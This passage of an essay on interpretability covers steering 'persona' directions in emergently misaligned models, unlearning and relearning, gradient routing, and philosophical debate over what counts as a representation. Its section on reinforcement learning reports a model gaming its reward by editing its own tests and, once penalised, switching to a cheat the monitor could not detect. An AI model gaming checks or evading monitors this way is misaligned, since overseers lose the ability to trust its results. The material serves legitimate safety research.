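3. They steered the misaligned models the opposite way along these ten, to see whether the bad answers stopped.

The most powerful direction, named "toxic persona", is most active on quotations from morally questionable characters. Adding it made the original GPT-4o misbehave, and subtracting it suppressed the misbehaviour of the fine-tuned models. The change in its activation also separated every misaligned model in the comparison from every aligned one.

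No single direction controls all of the bad behaviour. The toxic persona direction led to more illegal recommendations but not more factual errors, while a direction for sarcasm did lead to errors. No single direction reproduced the mix of bad behaviour seen in any fine-tuned model. OpenAI's follow-up from December 2025, *Helpful assistant features suppress emergent misalignment*, looked at directions whose activation had fallen in the misaligned models. Restoring one of them, which is normally active when the assistant starts to reply, brought the rate of misaligned answers below 1% in all of these models. These directions seem to suppress bad behaviour, but lowering them in the original model often did little to cause it.

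The main result has held up in other models. *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues, 2026) studied four models whose weights are public. Steering along single directions made aligned models give misaligned answers up to 62% of the time, and returned misaligned models nearly to normal.

In *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026), fine-tuning Llama-3.3-70B on risky financial data raised its misaligned rate from 0% to 40.7%. Steering the fine-tuned model towards honesty made it more honest than the original model, but only reduced the misaligned rate to 24.2% or 20.8%, depending on the method. This doesn't contradict the earlier findings, because the vector was for honesty, but it suggests that an engineer who repairs one trait can't count on the others recovering with it.

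Zeng and colleagues came closest to a failed replication when they tried to find an "evil" direction in gpt-oss-20b. The standard recipe failed because the model refused to write the evil examples, which left nothing to average. However, the original model did have a usable direction, since a vector from a fine-tuned variant worked on it, although some refusals still appeared in its written reasoning.

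### Switches and lamps

A control point in a model is a place where a small change turns a behaviour up or down. A store holds what the model needs to produce the behaviour, so a model that lost it would have to learn the behaviour again. A light switch is only a control point, because the lamp still works after someone removes the switch. Steering experiments are good evidence that a direction is a control point, but they don't show that it is also a store.

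Persona vectors probably don't contain the know-how for the behaviour they trigger. *Where is the Mind?* (Beckmann and Butlin, 2026) describes them as "gateway features", which open up ways of responding that the weights already contain. It gives the example of a model that learned to answer a coding question with a command that deletes files, and then named Hitler when asked whom it would invite to dinner. Nothing in the fine-tuning data was about dinner guests, so the model must already have been able to give that sort of answer, and fine-tuning made it likely to do so.

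Astra's edit to the looping model amounted to steering. Beckmann and Butlin explain that some kinds of fine-tuning can also amount to steering, by adding the same vector to the residual stream at every token. If that vector points along a persona direction, a very small change to the weights can have very broad effects, because the rest of the model produces most of the change in behaviour.

Research on reasoning models distinguishes what triggers a behaviour from the ability to carry it out. These models have had extra training to work through a problem in writing before answering, and they often backtrack, or give up on one approach and try another. *Reasoning-Finetuning Repurposes Latent Representations in Base Models* (2025) computed a backtracking direction from the activations of a base model, which had not had this extra training. Adding that direction to the reasoning model made it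 backtrack about as reliably as adding a direction computed from the reasoning model itself. Neither direction made the base model backtrack. Finding the direction in the base model therefore did not show that the base model knew how to backtrack.

The base model may already have other reasoning skills too. *Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When* (2025) tests this by building a hybrid in which the base model writes the text and a classifier taken from the reasoning model determines when to add a vector for a particular kind of reasoning step. If the hybrid reasons nearly as well as the reasoning model, the reasoning model's extra training mostly taught it when to use skills the base model already had. However, the researchers train the vectors to make the base model predict the same next words as the reasoning model, so the vectors may add a little know-how that the base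 model lacked.

### Whether a removed skill comes back

The usual way to test whether an edit removed a skill or only switched it off is to retrain the edited model on that skill and see how quickly the skill returns. The best comparison is a model that never had the skill because its developers filtered the relevant text out of its training data. If the edited model relearns the skill much faster than the comparison model learns it, the edited model kept most of what it needed.

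Methods that remove knowledge from a finished model tend to hold up badly when the model is retrained. One of them, RMU, fine-tunes the model so that its activations become scrambled on the unwanted topic. After Shilov and colleagues used RMU to remove biology from a model, the model regained its original level in biology within 50 training steps. A model trained without biology articles took 325 steps, and one trained without medicine, chemistry and environment articles as well took 350. Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026), in *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, found the same weakness in another such method, MaxEnt. After some retraining, the model performed nearly as well on the removed subjects as if nothing had been removed.

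Fine-tuning can correct a bad disposition just as quickly. Wang and colleagues took their GPT-4o model that had been trained on insecure code and fine-tuned it on correct code. After 35 steps, only 0.1% of its answers were misaligned. Fine-tuning on correct health advice instead worked almost as well, leaving 0.5%, but the resulting model was more likely to write insecure code than the one fine-tuned on correct code. The health advice had mostly removed the broad disposition to give misaligned answers but left more of the narrow habit of writing insecure code, so whether the repair succeeded depends on which of these the engineer meant to fix. If 35 steps can remove a disposition, it is probably also fairly easy to restore.

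### Training a skill into chosen weights

In ordinary training, any example can change any weight. Gradient routing, which Cloud, Goldman-Wetzler and colleagues (2024), in *Gradient Routing*, introduced, limits which weights each example can change. Their procedure for making a skill removable has three steps:

1. Expand: add extra neurons to some of the model's layers.
2. Route: train the model from scratch. On chosen words in texts about the unwanted topic, slow down, stop or even reverse learning in the original neurons of those layers, so that the extra neurons do most of the learning.
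3. Ablate: delete the extra neurons, then train briefly on other text to repair the damage.

One test of gradient routing used a small model trained on children's stories. The unwanted stories, about a fifth of the total, were those that mentioned forests or trees. When all of them were labelled, filtering them out was the most robust method. When some labels were missing, gradient routing removed more than filtering did, even after the model was retrained on 64 of the unwanted stories.

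Cloud and colleagues use what they call absorption to explain why deleting neurons could work better than never training on the labelled stories. The labelled stories turn the extra neurons into good predictors of forest stories. These neurons then help to predict unlabelled forest stories too, so there is less error left for the other weights to learn from. With filtering, the whole model learns from every forest story that the filter misses. In another experiment, they routed only the word "California" to a single number in the residual stream, but related words such as "Oregon" and "Sacramento" also became associated with that number.

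In a model with 0.7 billion weights, Cloud and colleagues routed 20 words related to virology to 80 neurons in each of eight layers. Deleting those neurons raised the model's prediction error by 1.69 on hazardous biology texts and by 1.94 on ordinary text, so the deletion initially did more damage on ordinary text than on its target. The researchers then repaired the model with 32 steps of training on ordinary text and retrained it on two of the hazardous texts. Afterward, its error was still 0.18 above the original level on hazardous texts, but only 0.03 above on ordinary text.

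Shilov and colleagues developed a version that does less damage, called selective gradient masking. Before training, they reserve a small part of every layer for the unwanted subject. In their Wikipedia experiment this was one of 32 attention heads and 64 of 4,096 neurons, and the subject was biology. They then treat three kinds of text differently:

| Text | Weights the model uses to predict it | Weights that learn from it |
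|---|---|---|
| Labelled as biology | All | Only the reserved ones |
| Labelled as something else | All except the reserved ones | All except the reserved ones |
| Unlabelled | All | All |

After training, they set the reserved weights to zero. The step in the second row of the table helps prevent the kind of damage that Cloud and colleagues saw, because the rest of the model has already been trained to work without the reserved weights. Most text can stay unlabelled, as 90% of the articles on other subjects did in the Wikipedia experiment.

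The resulting model, with 254 million weights, did worse on biology than either filtered model at the same level of performance on other subjects. It took 350 steps to relearn biology, as many as the more strictly filtered model. In a separate test, the researchers removed Spanish from a bilingual model after leaving a fifth of the Spanish text, about 144 million tokens, unlabelled. The remaining weights learned about as much Spanish from the unlabelled text as an ordinary model would from one million tokens.

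The method's main drawback is that the model needs about 5% or 6% more computing to reach the same general performance. Like filtering, it also doesn't stop someone from putting the missing information into the prompt, or from retraining the model if they have the weights and enough biology text. But they would have to retrain it without the head start that RMU leaves in place.

Roland and colleagues extended the idea to models with up to 5 billion weights and to several subjects at once. Their method, GRAM, gives each sensitive subject its own module of extra neurons. Training on virology, for example, always updates the virology module but only sometimes updates the general weights. One model with 800 million weights had modules for virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and specialised code. Deleting modules gave nearly the same result as training separate models on filtered data. Since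 each of the four modules can be kept or deleted, one training run allows 16 combinations.

Roland and colleagues found that a simpler method did about as well as GRAM in the main tests. They trained a model on filtered data and then taught it each sensitive subject through a removable LoRA adapter. GRAM did better when they switched on several modules together or removed half of the labels. They also point out that larger models remained better than smaller ones at the subjects they had supposedly forgotten, even though the larger models fell further behind models of their own size trained on all the data.

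### Training a disposition into chosen weights

In *Gradient Routing Localizes and Removes Unintended Behaviors in RL*, Ward, Hu and colleagues (2026) applied the same idea to reward hacking, in which a model learns to exploit a loophole in its reward. This can happen because reinforcement learning strengthens whatever behaviour earns a reward.

The main experiment used Qwen3-8B and a number puzzle. The model had to combine given numbers to reach a target, and return both its solution and the code to test it. It earned the reward if its solution passed its own test, so it could cheat by changing the test. A monitor caught only the crudest cheat, which was to replace the test with one that always passes.

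After being penalized whenever the monitor caught it, the model stopped using the crude cheat and learned another, which was to remove the rule that each number may appear only once. It did this on about 26% of attempts, and the monitor detected none of these cases.

Ward and colleagues instead added two sets of neurons to the model, one to keep and one to delete. When the monitor flagged an attempt, only the neurons to be deleted learned from it. The reward stayed the same, so the model gained nothing by evading the monitor. Before deletion, the model used the crude cheat on up to 38% of attempts. After deletion, it rarely used any kind of cheat, and on a version of the puzzle with no loophole it solved about 16 percentage points more problems than before training. The cheats that the monitor couldn't see never became established, presumably because the model was already earning the reward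 with the crude one.

The routing mattered, because in a control experiment where both sets of neurons learned from every attempt, deleting the second set left a model that still cheated about 22% of the time. The method also required training the model, without the neurons to be deleted, on separate programming problems that had no loophole. Developers may not always have suitable problems.

### Something to find or something to build

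To delete a skill so that it doesn't come straight back, it is better to build localisation in during training than to look for it afterwards. Searches of finished models have found good places to control behaviour, but methods for removing knowledge from these models tend to leave it easy to recover. If developers confine a skill to one part of a model during training and then delete that part, the result is close to a model that never learned the skill. Whether a skill is localised at all also depends on training, as the AdamW result shows, so there may be no useful answer to where an ordinary model stores Spanish.

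Building separability into a model usually means deciding in advance what to remove. Mixture-of-experts models offer a partial way around this. Each layer has many alternative feed-forward blocks, or "experts", and uses only a few for each token. *EMO* (2026) restricts all the tokens in a document to the same small pool of experts. Since a document is usually about one subject, groups of experts come to specialise without anyone labelling the subjects. *Towards Architectural-Level Safety Control* (2026) starts from an already trained mixture-of-experts model and uses selective gradient masking to move hazardous knowledge into experts that developers can then remove.

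Engineers will still have to search for faults that nobody expected. No one had reserved neurons for the loops that Astra repaired, and a control point was enough to fix them, because it doesn't matter much if the model could easily learn to loop again. Relearning matters much more for virology, so developers have a reason to set weights aside for that knowledge before training. They still have to delete those weights and retrain the model to find out whether the knowledge was stored in them.

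## When an editable structure counts as a representation

Suppose developers delete a block of neurons, and the model then takes as long to relearn virology as a model that was never trained on it. This is good evidence that those neurons stored something the model needed, but they may not have represented anything about viruses. A circuit needs its fuse in order to work, even though the fuse doesn't represent anything.

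If a structure stands for the Eiffel Tower's location, and the model uses it that way, then editing it should also change whatever the model works out from that location. An engineer could therefore predict the effects of the edit from what the structure means. If the structure helps cause the output but doesn't stand for anything, the engineer has to discover those effects by experiment.

### The job description challenge

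*Demands on a representational theory* argues that anyone who claims that part of a brain or computer is a representation has to explain how it functions as one in that system. Ramsey calls this the "job description challenge" and compares it to what biologists must do when they claim that a structure in the body is a pump. They have to explain how it moves material from one place to another. Saying only that it absorbs a chemical isn't enough, because that describes a sponge.

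Ramsey wants an account that explains a part's job mechanically but still lets us recognise that job as representing. What the part is about must be relevant to what the system does with it. An account fails if it relies on something inside the system reading and understanding the representation, because that leaves the representing unexplained. It also fails if it reduces representing to something so ordinary, such as having effects, that nearly every working part would count. Ramsey admits that deciding whether an account is good enough takes some judgment.

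Explaining where a representation gets its content is a separate task from explaining how it serves as a representation. A compass needle carries information about direction because its position depends on magnetic north, but it serves as a representation by informing the person who looks at it. A network has no person inside it to read its internal states, so how it uses a representation needs a different explanation.

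It is also not enough that we can describe a system as having representations. We can describe a rock as believing that it should keep very still, but this doesn't help to explain the rock. Ramsey applies his challenge to four notions of representation:

| What supposedly represents | Example | Ramsey's verdict |
|---|---|---|
| The inputs and outputs of a sub-task | The running total in a program that multiplies by adding | A representation |
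| A part of an inner model | A name in a stored family tree | A representation |
| A receptor | A brain cell that responds to edges | A relay |
| A whole system's dispositions (tacit representation) | The weights of a trained network | A disposition |

He finds the first two mainly in classical theories of the mind, and the others mainly in theories about neural networks and the brain. He compares the newer theorists to Copernicus, who kept the solid spheres that carried the stars around the Earth in Ptolemy's system, although the stars no longer moved in his own.

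### Sub-tasks and family trees

A program can multiply 4 by 3 by adding 4 three times, giving running totals of 4, 8 and 12. Ramsey thinks we can understand the inner process as addition only if we take its inputs and outputs to stand for numbers. More generally, Sprevak (2011) explains in *Review of Representation Reconsidered* that classical theories divide a large computation into smaller ones, each of which needs its own representations to work on. If an engineer changes the running total from 8 to 9 before the last addition, the answer will be 13. We can predict this from what "9" stands for, without knowing how the machine stores it.

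Multiplication is a convenient example because its sub-task is also about numbers. In *Representations gone mental*, Morgan (2013) objects that the point of dividing up a task is to reach parts that don't represent the things the whole task is about. For example, a program that recognises faces may have parts that only compare the brightness of neighbouring pixels.

Ramsey uses a family tree to explain inner models. Suppose someone has to work out how the members of a large family are related. They write down the names and draw arrows for relations such as "parent of". If "parent of" arrows run from Ann to Ben and from Ben to Cora, they can conclude that Ann is Cora's grandparent, even if nobody told them.

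We can replace the names and labels with meaningless symbols and give the diagram to a machine, with the rule that two F arrows in a row make a G. The machine understands nothing about families, but it still gives correct answers, because the symbols are related to each other as the people are. Ramsey thinks we can't explain this success unless we take the symbols to stand for the people.

If an engineer changes one arrow so that Dora replaces Ann as Ben's parent, the machine will also make Dora Cora's grandparent. Cohen and colleagues found that edits made to language models with ROME often don't carry over to related facts in this way. This is some evidence that the edited weights weren't part of an inner model that the system used to draw conclusions. It is weak evidence, though, because the edit may have bypassed such a model elsewhere.

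### Receptors as relays

A receptor is a part that responds reliably to some condition. Neuroscientists have described cells that respond to edges, faces or places, and cells in a frog's eye that act as "bug detectors". Ramsey doesn't think that responding reliably makes something a representation. The metal strip in a thermostat also responds reliably, bending as the room warms. Morgan's account of the argument uses the example of an automatic tap, where an infrared sensor turns on the water when hands approach. The handle on an older tap does the same job, and we don't think the handle represents anything, so doing that job doesn't make the sensor a representation either.

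The philosopher Fred Dretske proposed a stricter condition, that a part represents something if the system acquired the part, through evolution or learning, because it responds to that thing. Ramsey replies that this is still too weak. As Sprevak explains, a gun's firing pin reliably connects the pull of the trigger to the shot, and it is in the gun for that reason, but it doesn't represent the trigger. Similarly, someone who plants a tree to get shade at the right time of day relies on the connection between the shadow and the sun, but they use it to stay cool, not to find out where the sun is.

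Being localised and editable is not enough to make something a representation. A thermostat's strip is a receptor that an engineer can find and adjust so that the heating switches off two degrees later, without affecting anything else in the house. By Ramsey's standard, the strip is still only a relay. The same goes for much of what researchers have found in language models. Some parts respond to the first character of an emoticon, and one direction correlates with the start of a loop. Engineers have edited both, but so far we know only that they correlate with certain conditions and influence what comes next.

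However, both Sprevak and Morgan point out that the argument only shows that a part doesn't represent simply by being a receptor. The part might still represent for some other reason. For example, an edge detector could be one element of a larger inner model of the visible scene. It would then do the same kind of job as a name in the family tree, and Ramsey should accept it as a representation.

### The case against tacit representation

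Receptors are at least identifiable parts. People tend to speak of tacit representation when they can't find a part that corresponds to a piece of know-how. Network A accepts "Dogs have fur", although none of its weights or hidden units is about dogs in particular, so one might say that the weights represent this fact tacitly, as a whole. According to Ramsey, tacit notions of representation assume a close link between a system's dispositions and what it supposedly represents. The argument against them goes roughly like this:

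1. A trained network has its know-how because its weights dispose it to turn certain inputs into certain outputs.
2. Many things have dispositions without representing anything.
3. So having a disposition isn't enough to make something a representation.
4. For the weights to represent the know-how, what they are about would have to be relevant to what they do.
5. People who call the weights tacit representations point only to the dispositions.
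6. So they have given no good reason to think that the weights represent anything.

Line 1 is nearly true by definition if know-how is whatever enables a system to perform a task. Line 2 is hard to deny, since a round stone is disposed to roll downhill and its shape doesn't represent rolling. It remains hard to deny even though a network's dispositions are far more complicated than a stone's and training produced them for a purpose, because a complicated gravel-sorting machine also has complicated dispositions and the firing pin also has a purpose.

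A better response is to reject line 5 by showing that the weights do something more, such as reproducing the structure of the subject the network has learned about. The argument shows only that the dispositions alone aren't enough, so it leaves this response open.

Ramsey also doubts that the same weights could represent many distinct things at once. The memory with two weights makes this less puzzling, because each item has its own key and an engineer can subtract either one. But the fact that the items are separate doesn't show that either one represents anything.

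Morgan thinks Ramsey's argument relies on a misleading picture of explicit representation, in which a symbol is like a word printed on a page. Even in a classical computer, a symbol may be scattered across memory, and it is that particular symbol because of how the processor reads it. So a classical symbol depends on dispositions too. This is a good reply to anyone who thinks a representation has to be easy to see. I don't think it defeats Ramsey, who counts the marks in the family tree as representations because of how the machine uses them. He could agree that a scattered symbol represents nothing until something uses it in that way.

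The argument also applies to tacit knowledge in Davies's sense. A causal common factor could be involved in every answer about the Eiffel Tower just as the firing pin is involved in every shot. Davies requires the system's inputs and outputs to stand for something, but doesn't require this of the mechanism between them.

### Models spread over many weights

Representations needn't be localised either. Ramsey's account of inner models requires only that the elements are related to each other in the same way as the things they stand for, and that the system uses this correspondence. A computer could scatter the names and arrows of the family tree across its memory and still have a model of the family, as long as it could follow the arrows.

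A neural network might have such a model in a distributed form. Morgan discusses criticism of Ramsey by the philosophers Calvo Garzón and García Rodríguez, who argue that some networks do. They mention a network that Geoffrey Hinton trained on family relationships in 1986, which could work out relationships that weren't in its training data. If this ability makes the written family tree a model, they see no reason to treat the network differently.

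They support this with cluster analysis, which groups a network's hidden activations by similarity. In a trained network, the distances between groups often reflect real similarities between the things the network has learned to sort. Ramsey replies that such groupings show how the hidden units respond, but not that they serve as representations. That seems right, because any network that sorts things well has to respond to them in some orderly way, and a researcher can map those responses even if the network makes no use of the distances between them. An experimenter could test whether the network uses the distances by moving an activation from one group to another and checking whether the network then produces outputs that fit the new position.

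Calvo Garzón and García Rodríguez also borrow a proposal to treat all the weights leading into one hidden unit as a single item, which would answer Ramsey's worry that the same weights have to represent everything. But Network A learned sixteen statements and has only four such items, each with sixteen weights. The proposal might show that a network's weights mirror the structure of a subject, but it wouldn't give an engineer a separate item for "Dogs have fur".

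Othello-GPT is a more recent candidate for a network with an inner model. *Representation in large language models* (Yetman, 2025) describes how researchers trained it on lists of moves from the board game Othello, without telling it the rules or what the board looks like. At its best, it made legal moves 99.99% of the time. When the researchers retrained it on data that left out a quarter of the game tree, it still made legal moves 99.98% of the time on ordinary games. Yetman takes this as evidence that it wasn't looking up memorised sequences, since many of the test sequences weren't in the data. The success rate fits with an inner model of the board, but we can't tell from it where in the network that model would be, or whether it would be in one place.

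The other reply from Calvo Garzón and García Rodríguez is that classical symbols fail Ramsey's test too. If someone cuts a map into squares and puts them back in the wrong order, a secret agent who has memorised the right order can still find the way with it, so a map can be useful without matching the terrain directly. They conclude that any map, even an ordinary one, is useful because its user has learned to read it. A machine that doesn't understand anything has no such user, so its family tree would not be a representation either.

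Ramsey can answer with his example of a toy car that has a curved groove in the same shape as the road. As the car moves forward, a rudder follows the groove and turns the wheels, which keeps the car on the road. The groove's shape guides the car without anyone reading it. A machine could also use the cut-up map if it had a mechanism for looking up the squares in the right order. I think this deals with the worry about users. But if a groove can be a representation because of how a rudder follows it, it is harder to say why the strip in a thermostat isn't one.

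### Whether receptors are simple models

Morgan argues that there is no real distinction between receptors and inner models. To make Ramsey's notion of a model precise, Morgan uses an account by the psychologist C. Randy Gallistel, which has three conditions:

1. Relations between the states of the inner system match relations between the states of the outer one.
2. Changes in the outer system cause the changes in the inner one.
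3. The inner system guides behaviour towards the outer one.

The last two conditions are needed because a structure can match something without representing it. For example, a map of the New York subway might happen to match the connections between some neurons in your brain.

Receptors in Dretske's sense seem to meet all three. Fruit flies have temperature-sensitive neurons that help them avoid extreme heat. The neurons' activity varies in proportion to the surrounding temperature, so differences in activity match differences in temperature, which makes the neurons a simple model of it. Even a part with only two states can match something in this way. Morgan says that a car's oil light is as much a measuring instrument as its fuel gauge, but makes fewer distinctions.

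The internal clocks that keep most organisms in step with day and night also meet both Gallistel's conditions and Dretske's. Ramsey has agreed with Morgan that even a plant's clock might count as this kind of representation, because Ramsey's criterion is whether a system uses an inner stand-in. The Somalian cavefish has evolved in darkness for millions of years, and its clock has a period of 47 hours. That clock doesn't track anything outside the fish that it helps the fish deal with, so it meets neither set of conditions.

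Morgan's argument shows that Ramsey can't draw a sharp line. Morgan allows that some models are richer than others, but denies that this affects whether they are representations. In Ramsey's defence, the challenge was about what we gain by calling something a representation, and we gain much more in some cases than in others. A machine can combine the elements of a family tree to reach conclusions that nobody put into it, and it is hard to explain why those conclusions are true without mentioning the family. The oil light has nothing to combine, and if we call it a model of the oil pressure, we learn little more than that low pressure switches it on. But this defence also weakens the case for calling the groove in the toy car a representation, because the groove doesn't combine anything either.

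Whether a row in the table of capitals counts as a representation may depend on how other parts of the system use it. If only one routine reads the French row, and all it does is print the second cell, the row does little more than link "France" to "Paris". There is a better case for calling it a representation if other routines also use it to plan journeys or work out time differences. The row is equally localised and easy to edit in both cases.

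### Testing for information and use

Some of these questions can be tested experimentally. In *Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing*, Harding (2023) proposes three criteria for saying that a pattern of activations represents a property, such as whether a word is a noun. The activations must carry information about the property, the system must use that information to perform its task, and the activations must be able to misrepresent the property.

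To test for information, Harding trains a probe to read the property from the activations, and checks it on inputs outside its training data. But information is common. *The Presupposition Problem in Representation Genesis* (2026) notes that tree rings carry information about a tree's age without any cognitive system being involved. *Use and usability* (2026) adds that a scientist may be able to decode information from one brain area even if that information never reaches the rest of the brain. Such information would play no part in behaviour.

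The test for use requires an intervention. Harding imagines asking the language model BERT to fill the gap in "The man with the children ___ at us". BERT correctly assigns a higher probability to "waves" than to "wave", perhaps because it represents "man" as singular. The experimenter then removes the information about singular and plural from the activations and changes nothing else. If BERT was using that information, it should now assign the two words about the same probability.

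Removing the information is difficult because nobody knows exactly how the later layers use it. Harding therefore requires the intervention to reduce how much of it every plausible kind of probe can recover. The same activations may also carry information about the structure of the sentence, and if the intervention damages that too, a worse answer is weak evidence that the system was using the information the experimenter meant to remove. An engineer editing the system faces the same risk of changing more than intended.

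The misrepresentation criterion is meant to help explain a model's errors. In another of Harding's imagined examples, BERT rejects "John danced waltzes across the room" as ungrammatical, and one possible explanation is that it has mistaken "waltzes" for a verb. To test this, an experimenter could change the activations to those of a noun and see whether BERT then accepts the sentence. We also need some standard for calling a response a mistake. *Use and usability* gives the example of treating a face-like object as a face, which is an error if we assume the system's task is to find real faces.

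Yetman leaves out misrepresentation and gives four conditions that are together sufficient for representation: an internal state carries information about some feature, the system can exploit that information, doing so enables robust behaviour related to the feature, and the state plays a causal role in that behaviour. Someone who can use a map of Toronto only to soak up spilled milk is not exploiting its information about the streets. Yetman also objects that errors in a representation needn't cause failure. A map that is right about the highways and wrong about everything else works well for a driver who stays on the highways.

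Yetman and Harding also disagree about tasks. Harding's criteria always concern one particular task, while Yetman thinks a representation should help to explain behaviour across many, as a map helps you get from any part of a city to any other. Yetman's view seems more useful for judging edits. If an edit meant to change where a model places the Eiffel Tower affects only its answers to direct questions about where the tower is, there is little reason to think the edit changed a representation of the tower's location.

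I doubt that Harding's three criteria or Yetman's four would satisfy Ramsey, because the strip in a thermostat seems to meet both sets. It carries information about the temperature, and the heating system uses it. It can arguably misrepresent the temperature too, since a lamp next to the thermostat will make it bend as if the whole room were warm. Harding does describe the three criteria as building blocks for a theory, not as a definition. But anyone who thinks the strip is only a relay will want something more, while someone who agrees with Morgan can accept it as a very simple representation.

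A pragmatic approach makes this disagreement less important. Yetman quotes the philosopher Rosa Cao, who expects a change to a representation to alter behaviour "in intelligible ways relating to the putative content". Harding suggests that testing first and leaving the choice of theory open could be seen as a version of what Cao calls "representational pragmatism". This suits engineers because it ties talk of representation to what they can predict and control. Damaging random weights may change the model's answer about the tower, but nobody could predict how from what those weights are supposed to mean. An edit that makes the model place the tower in Rome passes part of Cao's test if the new answer carries over to paraphrases, but fails another part if the model still gives directions to the tower along the Seine.

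In a 2025 paper, David Chalmers sets a more ambitious goal, which he calls propositional interpretability. He wants to interpret AI systems in terms of attitudes, such as believing or wanting that something is the case, and ideally to log a system's attitudes over time. Finding what a structure is about isn't enough for this. A model might use the same representation of the Eiffel Tower when it states a fact, considers a possibility and writes a story, so an engineer who changes that representation hasn't necessarily changed a belief.

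### Interventions that mislead

Even an intervention that changes behaviour in exactly the expected way can give the wrong idea of how a model works. Suppose two numbers in a network's hidden state are x and y. In sentences about the Eiffel Tower x is 1, and in sentences about the Brandenburg Gate it is −1, but later layers ignore it. Later layers would respond to y, but y is 0 in both kinds of sentence. The network actually finds its answer by another route, which contributes 1 for the tower and −1 for the Gate:

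score = contribution of the other route + 2y

A positive score gives "Paris" and a negative score gives "Berlin". An experimenter runs the network on a sentence about the Gate and copies various values from that run into a run on a sentence about the tower.

| What the experimenter copies | x and y afterwards | Score | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 1 and 0 | 1 | Paris |
| x | −1 and 0 | 1 | Paris |
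| y | 1 and 0 | 1 | Paris |
| The sum x + y, keeping x − y as it was | 0 and −1 | −1 | Berlin |

The sum of x and y only seems to represent the monument, because the network never uses the information it carries. The sum is 1 for the tower and −1 for the Gate, and copying it changes the answer as expected. But it carries this information only because of x, which has no effect on the answer, and copying it works only because this gives y a value that y never has in normal use.

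Makelov and colleagues described this problem in 2023 and called it an "interpretability illusion". They reported examples in real language models and connected the illusion to rank-one edits like ROME's. This connection might explain why an edit can work at a layer where tracing doesn't find the fact, and it would fit with the unusually strong signal that ROME edits produced in GPT-2 XL. Wu and colleagues (not the Wu of the theorem about memory cells) replied that the definition of an illusion was too broad, since it would also cover explanations that seem good. They attributed the examples in real models to how Makelov and colleagues had trained and tested their interventions. The arithmetic shows that the illusion is possible, but not how common it is in real models.

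Another problem arises in causal abstraction, where researchers swap values between two runs of a network (an interchange intervention) to show that it carries out a particular algorithm. They need a mapping between the network's activations and the algorithm's variables. If the mapping is too flexible, it can perform the computation that the researchers attribute to the network.

Suppose a network reads two digits, each 0 or 1, and reports whether they are the same. An early layer has copied the digits but not yet compared them. A researcher chooses a mapping that turns the two digits into a different pair, which records whether they match and what the second digit is. The digits 1 and 0 become "different, 0". The researcher replaces "different" with "same" from another run, and translates "same, 0" back into the digits 0 and 0. The later layers compare these and report that they are the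 same. Only the mapping has compared the digits at the early layer, but because the swap always succeeds, the layer appears to represent whether they match.

*The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (2025) argues that causal abstraction becomes vacuous without limits on the mapping. With non-linear mappings, swaps gave the expected result more than 80% of the time even in randomly initialised models, which haven't learned anything. Most researchers avoid the problem by assuming that networks encode information linearly, as directions in their activations. This assumption rules out the mapping in the two-digit example, because no single direction encodes whether the digits match. But a network might encode some information non-linearly, and researchers who consider only linear mappings would miss it.

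As a precaution, researchers can run the same search on an untrained copy of the network. If the swaps work about as well there, their success in the trained network is not evidence of anything it has learned. Researchers can also test a swap on tasks they didn't use to find the mapping. For example, if a machine really uses a family tree and someone changes one arrow in it, the machine's answers about grandparents, cousins and in-laws should all change to fit the new family, including answers to questions nobody had thought of when the change was made.
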